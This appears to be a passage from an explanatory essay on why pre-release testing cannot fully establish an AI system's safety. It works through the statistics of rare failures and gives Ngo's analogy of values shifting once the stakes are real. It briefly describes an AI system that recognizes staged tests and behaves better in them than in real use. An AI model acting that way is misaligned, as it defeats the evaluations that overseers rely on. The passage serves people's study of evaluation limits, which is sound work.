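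High-stakes cases are the hardest to test. Suppose an AI system makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 independent trials. Its true rate of such mistakes could still be about one in 1,000, because a system with that rate would pass all the trials about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 serious mistakes in a million real decisions. Developers also have to stage most of these cases, and a system that recognizes a staged case may behave better than it would in a real one.

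Some changes in values might not happen until the stakes are real. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but doesn't think seriously about what to do with power until he has won the election. Questioning him during the campaign wouldn't reveal what he will decide, even if he answered honestly. If an AI system first systematizes its values when it meets a new kind of situation, tests before release can't show how its values will change, and developers would have to repeat the tests while the system is in use.
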